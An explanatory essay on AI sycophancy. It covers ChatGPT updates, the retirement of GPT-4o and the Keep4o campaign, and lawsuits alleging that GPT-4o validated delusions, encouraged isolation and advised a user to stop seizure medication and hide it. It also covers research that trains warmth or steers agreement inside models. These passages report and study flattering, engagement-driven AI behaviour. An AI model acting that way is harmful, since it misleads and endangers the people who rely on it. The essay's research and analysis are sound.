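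GPT-6 came to ChatGPT in October, in a version called Sol for paying users and a smaller one called Luna for free users. A week later, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of concealing features that made ChatGPT extremely flattering in order to keep people using it, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. OpenAI said its 29 October update would reduce overly flattering language, and the magazine expected it to remove openings such as "Excellent question!" Fourteen months earlier, OpenAI had promised "Good question" as a genuine touch of friendliness.

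The October update had other effects. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) took these results from OpenAI's safety report on Luna:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in a health test | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| Health questions, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| Harder health questions | 27.2 | 22.8 |
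| Mental health situations | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Higher scores are better. The drop on the mental health test is about three times the standard error OpenAI gave for the new version, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version also made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model from August.

OpenAI shortened the answers in the same update and may have changed other things, so these figures don't show that removing flattery made the model less accurate. They do show that an update described to users as a change of style can come with changes in substance. Infobae adds that OpenAI's note gave no sample conversations or comparative results for flattery, so outsiders could more easily measure what the update had made worse than whether it had reduced flattery.

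OpenAI began releasing GPT-6.2 to paying users on 23 November. It had tuned the model for everyday conversation and reported that it followed complex instructions 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5% for GPT-6, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). That might help people such as Istand if the model missed their qualifications because it lost track of details, but it would help less if the model detected them and added a caveat anyway.

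By then, some Pro subscribers had a new complaint about coldness. OpenAI was testing a merger of ChatGPT's ordinary chat with Work, a mode for completing tasks. One subscriber in TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* says the merged version behaves like "a standard AI assistant" and constantly asks, "would you like me to…" OpenAI had already tried to reduce unnecessary follow-up questions in May. Selecting "Latest" in the model menu restored something closer to the old chat, so the loss of personality depended at least partly on which mode or model answered.

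## The final retirement of GPT-4o

Subscribers who disliked the merged chat could choose another option from the menu, but GPT-4o had been unavailable there since February 2026. OpenAI had announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5.

Users got fifteen days' notice, an improvement on August 2025, when they got none, but it is debatable whether this was the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. He had also said in a livestreamed Q&A in late October that paying adults would keep the model, at least for now, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal report. Business, enterprise and education customers had longer and could use GPT-4o in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT tailored to a particular task, until 3 April,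 according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers could still use a model called GPT-4o through the API, but not the one most campaigners had been talking to. Those who wanted the same GPT-4o as ChatGPT's users had relied on a version called chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed on 17 February (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). A fixed version from November 2024 remained, but it lacked the updates of early 2025. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that month's improvements to a fixed version, but it had not done so by August 2026.

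### OpenAI's reasons and the 0.1% figure

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o in August 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it could now retire GPT-4o because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities, more support for creative work, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It added that almost everyone had moved to GPT-5.2 and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

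The announcement didn't mention harm. But in internal meetings, OpenAI officials said they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer models, people briefed on the decision told the Journal. Both this reason and the announced one may be true. If harm was the main reason, OpenAI might have retired GPT-4o even if many more people had been using it.

OpenAI wrote that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing GPT-4o each day. It didn't say whether "users" meant everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, everyone who used it that day, or only subscribers, and the number of people varies greatly depending on which it meant. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center. The daily and paying shares below are invented.

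| Meaning of "users" | Total | 0.1% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who used ChatGPT that week | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Everyone who used it that day, if half of weekly users did | 400 million | 400,000 |
| Subscribers only, if 5% of weekly users paid | 40 million | 40,000 |

The Journal took the figure to cover all ChatGPT users and estimated that it could mean hundreds of thousands of people. That is the most natural reading, but the percentage would be higher among people who could choose GPT-4o. Only people paying at least $20 a month had access to it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If 400,000 of 40 million subscribers did so, that would be 1%, ten times OpenAI's figure.

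A daily figure also misses people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week. Since September 2025, OpenAI had been switching some emotional conversations to other models even when the user had picked GPT-4o, so people who wanted it for those conversations had less reason to select it. The figure shows that the retirement directly affected a small share of users, but not that the other 99.9% preferred GPT-5.2. Most of them had no access to GPT-4o, and many others probably kept the default model.

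### What the Keep4o campaign asked for

Lai's study of #keep4o ended in mid-August 2025. Wu, an independent researcher, followed the hashtag until 31 March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts on X from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Wu defined a set of categories and had GPT-4o mini sort the posts by theme, by users' reasons and by their requests.

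About 93% of the posts were clear enough to sort, and 48% of those made a specific demand. The table shows how often each main demand appeared in those 27,560 posts. A post could make up to three demands.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explain decisions, answer users and take responsibility | 46.3% |
| Restore GPT-4o or keep it available | 42.1% |
| Stop changing its behaviour, for example by switching models mid-chat | 20.8% |
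| Let users choose their model and refuse a forced switch | 19.8% |
| Stop portraying its users as addicted or delusional | 12.9% |
| Give reasonable notice, time to move and adequate replacements | 11.6% |
| Preserve it for the long term, through fixed versions or open weights | 3.5% |

Releasing GPT-4o's weights would have let people run it on their own machines after OpenAI stopped providing it. The low share for long-term preservation may mean that most campaigners wanted the service they already had. But Wu's data end six weeks after the retirement, and more people may have supported preservation later.

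Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 30.6% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. Another 28.2% said that nothing else could adequately replace it. OpenAI added warmth settings in response to complaints about style, but these could do little for someone who missed a particular companion or objected to OpenAI making the decision alone.

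Wu's categories can't show how much of this attachment was to flattery. A post praising GPT-4o for empathy counts as a comment on style, whether the model had comforted the user after a death or approved a terrible plan.

The figures for demands are also less well tested than those for reasons. To check the reasons, Wu had five language models and one person sort 200 posts. For the six main reasons, the person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wu had not yet run this check on the demands or themes. After the first pass, Wu searched again for missed posts that belonged in easily overlooked categories, which may have raised those categories' shares compared with the others.

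As in Lai's study, the percentages describe posts by people who chose to use the hashtag, and Wu acknowledges that the sample can't represent all GPT-4o users. The posts support Wu's conclusion that a technically newer model may not be an effective replacement for everyone, but they can't show how many people lost something valuable.

### The lawsuits

While the campaign tried to keep GPT-4o, families of some users were suing OpenAI over it. Reports differ on the number of suits. A California judge consolidated 13 cases shortly before the retirement. By June 2026 the combined proceeding had at least 18, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Digital Trends, summarising the Journal's report of 10 October, gives at least 13 for GPT-4o alone. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four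 more private suits on 14 October. Those four, a June suit by the mother of Alice Carrier and an October suit by the parents of Bowen Wan bring the total from 18 to at least 24, though some may concern other models.

The plaintiffs describe several ways in which an agreeable model could do harm. These are allegations:

- **Confirming delusions.** Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025. The suits allege that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.
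- **Encouraging isolation.** Seven suits from November 2025 concern four suicides and three cases of severe delusions. In at least three of the seven, ChatGPT allegedly urged the user to cut off loved ones, according to *ChatGPT told them they were special*.
- **Affirming despair.** Carrier's mother alleges that ChatGPT validated her daughter's suicidal thoughts, criticised her partner and urged her to keep talking to it rather than to the people around her.
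- **Endorsing dangerous medical decisions.** Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication, and to hide this from her doctors. She died the day before the retirement, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

Each of these would be a failure of substance, whatever the tone.

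The November suits also claim that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before an expected Google announcement in May 2024. Families allege that OpenAI knew the model was excessively agreeable, according to *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that staff objected to excessive validation in the April 2025 update, but that update came almost a year after the launch, so the objections don't show what the company knew in 2024.

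Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona and seven other states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight later suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. A court could find that OpenAI misled parents about safety without deciding whether flattery caused anyone's death.

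OpenAI has called the cases heartbreaking and said it keeps improving how ChatGPT recognises distress. In response to the Wan suit, it said the case involved an older version, newer models were better at recognising urgent situations, and ChatGPT was no substitute for medical care. GPT-4o was still available to subscribers when Wan died, even if the newer models were better.

Two early rulings were procedural. One consolidated the 13 cases. In the other, on 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a state-court suit by the estate of Soelberg's mother was not sufficient grounds to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's own estate. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o had caused her death was a different question from whether it had caused his suicide. Neither ruling decided whether the model had caused either death.

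Establishing a cause will be difficult. According to Digital Trends, the Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but some of these cases involved other models, and the links alone don't show that a chatbot was responsible. Carrier's complaint covers messages from January 2024, four months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so a different model may have written some of the replies.

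### Whether adults should be able to keep it

Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, then helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, said her AI persona had made her more confident and comfortable. If they are right, OpenAI took away something that was helping them, because of what had happened to other people.

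The argument for choice doesn't depend on GPT-4o being safe for everyone. Adults may drink alcohol, climb mountains or stay in relationships their friends dislike, and they usually know more about their own lives than a company does. OpenAI could have kept the model for informed adults and added protections for people who showed signs of crisis. It endorsed "treating adults like adults" in the same announcement as the retirement. Removing the model also has risks, and Lampret feared that the loss could lead some users to suicide.

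Critics reply that GPT-4o influenced the judgement people used when they chose it. People involved in its training told the Journal that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates on their preferences. A model trained this way to please people may also persuade them that using it is good for them. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor on OpenAI's well-being council, said that GPT-4o's sycophancy "kept a lot of people glued to it", which could be harmful. On this view, a user's devotion to the model may be a symptom of the problem, as it can be with gambling.

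The critics' point is a good reason not to rely on testimonials alone, especially as Cheng and colleagues found that people often mistook flattery for fairness. But it doesn't justify dismissing every testimonial. If gratitude counts as evidence of harm, nothing a satisfied user says could count in the model's favour. Nor does attachment alone show harm, since people also become attached to good doctors and friends.

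Harm to others is harder for the users' side to answer. Soelberg's mother had not chosen to use GPT-4o. If the allegations are true, her son could not consent to the risk on her behalf, and warning him would not have protected her. This argument would justify removing the model only if such cases were common enough, or hard enough to prevent by other means, to outweigh what everyone else would lose.

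### What evidence would help to decide

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the benefits or the harms. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would appear in most cases even if every model were equally risky. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of delusional users. A study of people who are already deluded can't show how often chatbots make healthy people ill, or how many people they help.

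OpenAI's own estimates also don't isolate GPT-4o's effect. The company calculated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that another 0.15% showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Many people in distress would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so researchers need to compare GPT-4o's users with similar people who used another model.

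The retirement offered a good chance to test whether GPT-4o was helping or harming its users. OpenAI could have chosen at random which subscribers lost it in February and which lost it three months later, then, with their consent, compared the two groups. If GPT-4o had been helping people, those who lost it first should have done worse, and for longer than the first unhappy week. If it had been harming them, they should gradually have done better. OpenAI has not reported such a comparison.

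User satisfaction would be a poor measure, because a deluded user may be delighted with the model. Better measures would include sleep, work, contact with friends and family, use of treatment, and what relatives had noticed. Experts would still disagree about some replies. According to Platformer, clinicians who judged the answers OpenAI's newer model gave to people in crisis disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether an answer was desirable.

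A trial could measure ordinary benefits but would probably miss the rarest harms. If GPT-4o caused one extra death a year for every 10,000 regular users, there would be 40 extra deaths a year among 400,000 users. In a year-long trial with 2,000 of them, the expected number would be only 0.2, so the trial would most likely record none. Finding such an effect would require records from hundreds of thousands of people, which OpenAI could make available to independent researchers with privacy protections.

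The results might also support an option between keeping GPT-4o and removing it. If the harm fell mainly on people with recognisable signs of mania or psychosis, OpenAI could have restricted their access to the model. Transluce found in August 2026 that newer models had become much better at responding to users in obvious crisis but still struggled with less clear-cut cases, so such a restriction would miss some people. If the benefit came from GPT-4o's warmth rather than its approval, an equally warm model that was more willing to disagree should help Estrella and Lampret just as much.

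## Experiments that change warmth and agreement separately

A model as warm as GPT-4o but more willing to disagree could help people like Estrella and Lampret, but ChatGPT's releases can't show whether a company can build one, because OpenAI changed many things in each of them. In narrower experiments, some researchers trained models to sound warmer and checked whether the substance of their answers also changed, while others altered a model's internal activity as it wrote.

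### Training models to be warm

The most direct experiment on warmth appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after a 2025 preprint. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five existing assistant models to sound warmer. Four were open-weight models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b), and the fifth was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

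The researchers drew their training data from a public collection of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 answers, with a balance of factual, creative, technical and advice questions. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every answer in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. After comparing 50 rewrites with the originals, they used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models the warmer style. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

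The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the rewriting instructions. Most concern tone, such as using "we" and writing as if to a trusted friend, but others involve reassuring users and "acknowledging and validating" their feelings. Validating someone's feelings can turn into endorsing their beliefs, so the training data may have contained slightly more agreement as well as more warmth.

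The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. They asked some questions alone and others with an added sentence, such as one expressing sadness or a false belief ("I think the answer is London"). The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
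|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The average rise in errors on the plain questions was 7.4 points, and no single test averaged a rise of more than 8.6. That is substantial, since the original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test, but it is smaller than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The higher figures presumably come from particular models and conditions.

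Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. But deference to a stated belief can't explain most of their extra errors. In the analysis of false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user expressed no belief or emotion, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, so only about four points depended on the user stating one.

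Some of the plain questions hinted at a false answer, which may partly explain the rest. In a summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer no, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". A model that avoids disappointing people might accept a question's premise even if the user has no opinion about it.

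### What the cold models rule out

Any further training can damage a model, so the warm models' errors might have had nothing to do with warmth. To check this, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

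This rules out retraining alone, the chosen conversations, or learning any new style as the cause of the errors. The comparison is a little less well controlled for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to train its cold version more gently than its warm one, while they used identical settings for the two open models.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the errors. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. After adjusting for length, the warm models' error rate was still 7 points higher. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A company that relied on such tests could easily miss the damage, much as OpenAI's evaluations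 failed to detect the flattery in April 2025.

The cold models' answers were more direct as well as less affectionate, so their results don't show which part of the warm style did the harm. Directness may have protected their accuracy. A warm but direct style might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

Nor do the cold models' good results show that they were free of contrarianism, since every belief that the simulated users stated was false.

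They also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt, without retraining. This reduced accuracy less than retraining did, and less consistently across models and tests. But when users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and up to 12 for Llama-70b. If ChatGPT's warmth setting works by adding an instruction, as seems likely, it could affect accuracy in the same way. The size of any effect would depend on the model, and OpenAI has had plenty of opportunity to train its models to follow that instruction without becoming less accurate.

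### Finding a direction inside a model

Warmth training shows that warmth and agreement can change together, but not whether they have to. Looking inside the model helps answer that question. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. In a method called steering, researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a particular behaviour, then strengthen or weaken that pattern.

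Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used a simple version:

1. They collected answers that showed a behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim, and answers that didn't.
2. They ran both groups through the model and recorded the numbers at one layer at the end of each answer.
3. They averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the behaviour's "direction".
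4. While the model was writing new answers, they added a multiple of this direction to its numbers to encourage the behaviour, or subtracted it to discourage the behaviour.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. They average (4, 1, 7) when the model agrees with a false claim and (2, 1, 8) when it doesn't, so the direction is the difference, (2, 0, −1). If the numbers for a new answer are (3, 5, 6), adding the direction once gives (5, 5, 5), and subtracting it gives (1, 5, 7). The second number doesn't change because its average is the same whether or not the model agrees. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which have thousands of numbers.

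The researchers found directions for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and facts. For example, a user might say that 18 − 12 is 5 and ask what the model thinks. They kept only questions that the model reliably got right when nobody suggested an answer, so ignorance couldn't explain its agreement with a false claim. They had the user claim to be a mathematics professor, so that calling them brilliant for working out 18 − 12 would clearly be excessive.

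In Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The model apparently starts with a general signal for agreement and separates the two kinds only in later layers. The direction for praise was largely unrelated to either kind of agreement in every layer.

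### How separately the behaviours changed

Vennemeyer and colleagues steered each of the three behaviours and measured the effect on all three, because behaviours with different directions can still affect each other. The table gives the average change across the steered layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour they steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
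| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | True agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | True agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | True agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering one behaviour always changed it much more than the other two. The separation was least complete in the Llama model, where a large increase in praise also shifted one kind of agreement by nearly 8 points.

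The test of praise was also artificial. The researchers had the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a separate program judged whether the adjective was flattering. The result shows that steering can change the adjective without changing the answer to a sum, but not how the model would praise somebody's novel.

These tests began with a model that almost never agreed with false claims, so the researchers steered it towards agreeing with them. A company would want to reduce false agreement, which the researchers tried on harder questions about common misconceptions, including one from a user who suspects there is a secret military base under Denver airport. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Subtracting the direction for false agreement reduced this to 45.3%, while correct agreement went from 6.2% to 6.0%.

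The steering was selective but weak, since the model still agreed with misinformation nearly half the time. It also looks more selective in percentage points than relative to the starting levels. False agreement fell by about 9% of its original level and true agreement by about 3%, but true agreement started so low that it could hardly have lost many points.

In another test, a simulated user kept pressing a false assumption over several turns. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn sooner, while the direction for true agreement made almost no difference. But both directions raised the number of times the model changed its position, and by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10). The behaviours were therefore much harder to separate in conversation than in arithmetic.

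Praise also differs from a warm tone. A reply can be warm without making a claim about the user, such as "You are brilliant." *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. If ChatGPT tells the van's owner that her mistaken forecast is excellent, it both praises her and endorses the mistake, and no adjustment could remove one without the other.

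### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply the same method to whole character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can automatically extract a direction for a trait, such as sycophancy, from just a written description of it. They then add the direction to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken it, at the layer where steering has the strongest effect. The more of the sycophancy direction they add, the more sycophantic the model becomes. A company can also use a persona vector to monitor whether a trait is growing during training.

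An adjustment that smoothly raises or lowers sycophancy may still control more than one behavior. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that if the examples of sycophancy mix flattery with false agreement, the average difference between those examples and ordinary answers will contain some of each. Subtracting that difference could reduce both, even if the model represents them separately.

A direction for adjusting sycophancy also doesn't have to come from examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested ready-made directions for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, on two open models. Selected roles achieved 68% of the reduction on Gemma, and 98% on Qwen, that came from a direction designed specifically to counter sycophancy.

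There is less evidence about the side effects of this kind of steering. The sceptic and judge directions introduced no errors on 16 factual questions, but a model that got one in ten such questions wrong would still answer all 16 correctly nearly one time in five. The experiment didn't test general abilities such as writing code or reasoning through a long problem. A model steered toward the sceptic might also object to sound plans, which a test of sycophancy wouldn't reveal.

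### When less agreement is no improvement

Studies of these methods often highlight how far sycophancy fell. For example, *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering cut Qwen3-8B's sycophancy rate from 57.0% to 25.3% in one setting. A drop like this could mean that a model has become better at recognising false claims, or just that it agrees with people less.

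Suppose 200 people each make a claim to ChatGPT about their business plans, and half of the claims are true. The table compares an invented model with two possible fixes. A response counts as correct if the model agrees with a true claim or rejects a false one.

| Version | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 130 of 200 |
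| Agrees less often | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 130 of 200 |
| Judges better | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 160 of 200 |

Both fixes halve agreement with false claims, so a test that used only false claims would rate them equally. But the model that merely agrees less often is no better than the original at telling true claims from false ones, because it rejects 30 more good plans as well as 30 more bad ones.

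If users are usually right, this fix makes the model worse. If 160 claims were true and 40 false, and the rates of agreement stayed the same, the original would respond correctly 160 times and the model that agrees less often only 124 times. The people it wrongly corrected might well complain, as Istand did about GPT-5.3, even though the company's sycophancy score had improved.

### A model that stopped agreeing that the Earth is round

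Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested for this problem by writing opposing statements on 25 topics and giving both sides to Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The topics included matters of taste, such as tea and coffee, and settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth. He told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation and say whether it agreed, and he repeated each statement 20 times.

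Before steering, the model would agree that tea is better than coffee and also that coffee is better than tea. On topics where it agreed with both sides, it agreed with 93% of statements. Buchan then calculated the average difference between the model's activity when it disagreed and when it agreed, and shifted its activity in that direction to make it disagree more. Agreement on these topics fell to 9%.

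The model's agreement with true statements about settled facts fell by 20%, to 72%. (In another calculation, Buchan put the fall at 14%.) It became less willing to agree that the Earth is round, that vaccines don't cause autism and that the moon landing was real. It had almost never agreed with the false versions of these statements, so a test that used only those would have missed the problem.

A second test is even clearer evidence of overcorrection. When Buchan removed the instruction to act as a friend and asked neutrally, the model agreed with only 5% of the statements that had previously brought out its sycophancy, so there was almost no sycophancy to correct. Steering at half the original strength still cut its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, while the same steering with the friendly instruction cut it by only 3%.

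Strength mattered too. At twice the original strength, fewer than 68% of the model's replies were valid answers.

Buchan's result comes from one small model and one simple steering method. The method barely reduced sycophancy in a second model, Mistral-7B, so he couldn't tell whether it would have had the same side effect there. Much of the sycophancy he removed was also fairly harmless because it concerned matters like whether a chatbot prefers tea.

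### Overcorrection from instructions

An overcorrected model can stop committing to answers instead of contradicting people. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) describes an experiment in which users stated a false belief and the researchers added an instruction against sycophancy. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, DeepSeek went from a correct answer to an uncertain one at a rate of 21.8%, and Doubao at 20.9%. Qwen did so much less often. The instruction also made models less likely to adopt the false belief, by up to 6.5 points in some settings.

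*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four much newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then received a suggestion of a different answer. Half the suggestions were correct. They came either from the user or from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook.

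| Source of the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 adopted it | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as reliable | 27% | 98% |

By the usual measure, Opus 5 was far less sycophantic, but it was also far less likely to accept a correction from a textbook, even when the correction was right. Sonnet 5, by contrast, would have adopted nearly all the wrong answers that came with a good source.

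Opus 5 may have been more confident in its answers, which would make it harder for anyone to persuade. To account for this, Shapira and colleagues compared each model's behavior with and without an instruction not to defer to the user. Models given the instruction also deferred less to reliable sources, even though it didn't mention them. Across the frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

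The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answer about equally in both cases. This suggests that some of what people call sycophancy comes from giving too much weight to the user's claim as evidence, rather than from flattery.

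In two small open models, the researchers then identified the weights that contributed most to agreeing with users' false claims. They set 1,000 of these weights, out of billions in total, to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for the weights behind accepting such corrections, about a third of the 1,000 they found were among those they had set to zero.

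*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar conflict between resisting unsupported pressure and accepting real evidence. Using steering to separate the two brought only modest gains, which varied between models.

One precaution is to train on users who are right as well as users who are wrong. In the training examples in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), half the users answer a trivia question correctly and half answer it incorrectly. The training rewards the model for agreeing with users who are right and correcting those who are wrong, so it can't succeed by always disagreeing. The sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B, and from 52% to 28% in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. These falls are encouraging, but judging whether the precaution worked requires looking at how the models answered users who were right.

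### Why the results differ

Vennemeyer and colleagues could reduce false agreement with little effect on true agreement, but Buchan could not, and neither could Shapira and colleagues. Vennemeyer's and Buchan's results differ partly because of the examples they used. Buchan put all agreement in one group, so his steering direction included agreement with true statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues knew which claims were false and used only those to make theirs. Buchan also steered mainly at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that true and false agreement are hard to tell apart in early layers.

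The model's own knowledge probably also matters. In the arithmetic test, the model could already answer every question, so it could tell a mistaken user from a correct one. Shapira and colleagues included questions that models got wrong. On those questions, both correct and mistaken users contradict the model, and its own answer can't show which users are right. This would explain why reducing deference there also reduced useful corrections. It also fits the weaker steering on common misconceptions, where Vennemeyer and colleagues hadn't removed the questions the model couldn't answer, although those questions were also harder in other ways.

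Letting a model finish reasoning may help to separate giving in to the user from correcting its own mistakes. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model is stopped before it finishes reasoning, the two look like a single tendency to change its answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. When it can finish, they are distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Buchan required a yes or no before any explanation, which may have made true and false agreement harder to separate. If this applies to ChatGPT, it should be easier to reduce sycophancy without overcorrecting in its Thinking models than in its Instant ones.

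*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a released model may be less sycophantic than its base model, changing its answer less often, but still give the user's claim just as much weight. It might simply hold its first answer more firmly, in which case it would resist users on easy questions but could still give way on hard ones.

### How warmth can bring agreement with it

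The steering experiments are consistent with the finding that warmth training increased sycophancy, because a model can represent two behaviours separately and still learn them together. In human writing, people who comfort each other often avoid contradiction, soften bad news or tell white lies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this association from the text they train on. Training a model to write more like a comforting friend could therefore make it more agreeable, even if the facts in every training example stay the same.

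Ordinary training also doesn't prevent warmth and agreement from changing together unless the examples or rewards address it. A reward for warmth alone could score a kind endorsement of the van owner's plan at least as high as a kind warning. Steering avoids this problem only because researchers choose examples that differ in one respect.

A company might therefore be able to train warmth without the extra agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they haven't tested either idea. Researchers could also find the direction for false agreement in a model before warmth training, then check whether the training moves the model's activity along it. If so, that would connect the two kinds of experiment, which so far have used different models and different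 questions.

People may perceive these traits as connected even if a model can have one without the other. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), sycophancy had three parts in people's ratings of chatbots, uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (a fawning manner) and excitement, but all three belonged to one overall trait. People saw obsequiousness as bad, excitement as good, and uncritical agreement as neither. If ChatGPT's users react similarly, they will complain about fawning much sooner than about agreement, and a company that follows their complaints may fix the less harmful problem.

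### From test questions to ChatGPT

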